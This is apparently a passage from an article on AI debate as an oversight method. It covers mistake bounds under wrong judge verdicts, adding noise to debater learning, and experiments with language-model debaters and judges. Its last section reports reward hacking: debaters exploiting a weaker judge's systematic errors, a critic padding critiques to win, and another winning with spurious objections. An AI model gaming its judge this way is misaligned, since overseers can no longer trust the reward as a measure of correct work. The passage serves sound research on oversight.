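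They also give a strategy that makes at most 16kd mistakes on average for any class with a finite d. The debaters run 4k copies of the best deterministic learner:

1. A predicts the answer that most copies favour.
2. The debaters pick one copy at random and use its arguments.
3. Only that copy learns the verdict.

A wrong verdict therefore misleads only one copy, and at least 3k copies never receive one. Each of these makes at most d mistakes in the rounds when the debaters pick it, so together they make at most 4kd in those rounds. Whenever the majority is wrong, at least 2k copies are wrong, and at least k of those have received only correct verdicts. The debaters pick one of these k copies with probability at least 1/4, so the majority makes at most 4 × 4kd = 16kd mistakes on average.

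In ordinary online learning, Filmus and colleagues show that the best randomised learner makes

k + Θ(√(kL) + L)

mistakes, where L is the Littlestone dimension and Θ means "of the order of". With k = 100, a dimension of 10 and the hidden constants set to 1, this is about 142. In debate, the number is of order 1,000 for the hardest classes. The comparison even flatters debate, because Filmus and colleagues count disagreement with a wrong label as a mistake, whereas Lechner and colleagues count only predictions that are really wrong. When labels are wrong at random, ordinary learners do better still. By a bound in *Model Theory and Machine Learning* (2018), their expected mistakes against the true answers grow only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

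The difference arises because the debaters never see the right answers. Every true label is informative, so a learner who receives one false label soon receives enough true ones to outweigh it. A verdict shows only how the judge responded to one set of arguments. In the caffeine example, almost every debate ends in "not persuaded" whether the right answer is yes or no. Only the rare debates with the persuasive argument can show which answer is right, and the adversary can use all its wrong verdicts on those debates. The debaters also can't tell that they are making mistakes, so they have no reason to suspect the verdicts that misled them.

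This can make even a low error rate very harmful. If 1% of labels are wrong, an ordinary learner's error rate approaches 1%. But in the caffeine example with d = 50, an adversary who corrupts 1% of verdicts can keep a deterministic strategy wrong half the time throughout training.

### What the bounds do not cover

These worst-case results assume that the judge errs exactly when errors do the most harm, but a judge who errs at random will rarely hide the same argument every time. The strategy with 4k copies also requires knowing k in advance.

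The model assumes a deterministic judge, so it fits the stochastic oracle poorly. If three quarters of raters would call a study flawed, a fixed rule that gives the majority answer will still leave the other quarter of verdicts counted as wrong. On contested questions, the number of wrong verdicts, k, therefore grows in proportion to the length of training, even though the stochastic protocol is designed to allow this variation among raters.

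The number k counts training rounds, not steps within a debate, and a wrong verdict counts once however many arguments the debate had. The length of a debate affects the bounds only through d, so the bounds do not imply that longer debates are less reliable.

The upper bound of 16kd applies only to cooperating debaters. The lower bounds also apply to opponents, since playing against each other is one of the strategies open to any pair. Lechner and colleagues show that opponents can fail to learn even from a judge who never errs. In one example, B aims only to minimise its losses in the worst case, where A always has an argument that B cannot refute. B then loses every round whatever it does, so conceding every point is as good as any other strategy. If A starts with a wrong answer, which happens at least a quarter of the time, B may never expose it.

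Lechner and colleagues therefore propose not penalising B for rounds it could not have won. They prove that the debaters then make no more mistakes than the sum of their avoidable losses. But this bound can be weak. In another example, cooperating debaters make at most one mistake, while opponents who are optimal by the new standard may be wrong half the time, because A keeps guessing at a question whose answer the judge has already revealed. An A that remembered the verdict would also be optimal and would make at most one mistake, so the example shows a gap in the worst-case standard, not that opponents must fail.

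### Adding noise on purpose

Noise in the feedback can also help debaters learn. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) treats debate as a game that two players repeat many times, with every possible argument as a separate move. It measures a player's regret, which is how much more the player would have earned by playing the single best move every time.

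If a player always chooses the move that would have done best so far, an opponent who knows this can predict the choice and make it lose. The opponent can no longer predict the choice if the player adds random noise to each move's past score before picking the best. The expected regret over m rounds with N possible moves is then at most of order √(m ln N).

For arguments of 1,000 bits, N is 2^1000 but ln N is about 693. After a million rounds, the regret per round is about 0.03, ignoring a constant factor. Without the noise, an efficient algorithm may have regret of order √N, or 2^500, so it would learn nothing useful in practice. Both results assume that the player has a subroutine that finds the best move. Chen and colleagues call this subroutine an optimization oracle, and it stands for an AI model, not the human judge.

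They tried out the idea on 100 questions about texts that only the debaters could read. The same language model, gpt-3.5-turbo-16k, served as both debaters and as the judge. After each of up to five rounds, the judge stated how likely each side was to be right. The researchers added noise in two ways:

- **Reward noise.** Each debater saw the judge's probability with a separate random error added, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2.
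- **Debater sampling.** The debaters chose their words partly at random (at a temperature of 0.8) instead of always taking the most likely next word.

With each method, the judge chose the correct answer more often than in debates without noise, and the combination helped most. Only the combination's improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.045 in a one-tailed test), and it would not have been after a correction for testing three variants. The judge also left fewer debates undecided (p = 0.035). Since a judgement of exactly 50–50 counted as no answer, the noise may have helped partly by breaking ties.

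This early result doesn't show that noise improves training, because the researchers prompted the models but didn't train them. It doesn't contradict Lechner and colleagues either. The added noise averages to zero and doesn't change the judge's own verdict, and the theory assumes the best play in the game leads to the right answer.

Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan (2025), in *The Hidden Game Problem*, extended the theory to games in which only a small, unknown set of r moves is good, as when most strings of words make no sense as arguments. Their algorithm also relies on added noise. It limits swap regret to order √(m r³ log r), regardless of how many bad moves there are. Swap regret is how much a player could have gained by consistently replacing each of its moves with another. They report no experiments.

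### Training against a judge with systematic errors

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did train debaters, and the researchers reduced noise instead of adding it. One model learned both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions. A weaker AI judge gave eight independent verdicts on each exchange, and each side's reward was its share of the votes. The researchers knew the correct answers but did not use them in debate training, so the debaters had to learn from verdicts alone, as in the theory.

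Averaging the verdicts does not remove the judge's systematic errors. A model trained without a critic learned to exploit those errors, so its reward kept rising while its solutions became less accurate. Adding a critic kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with a critic, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. More importantly, accuracy with a critic stayed close to its peak as training continued.

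The critic could also exploit the judge. In preliminary runs with no length limit, its critiques grew longer until it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured wordy arguments. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words, which also left less room for valid objections. They contrast their result with a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the solutions became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.
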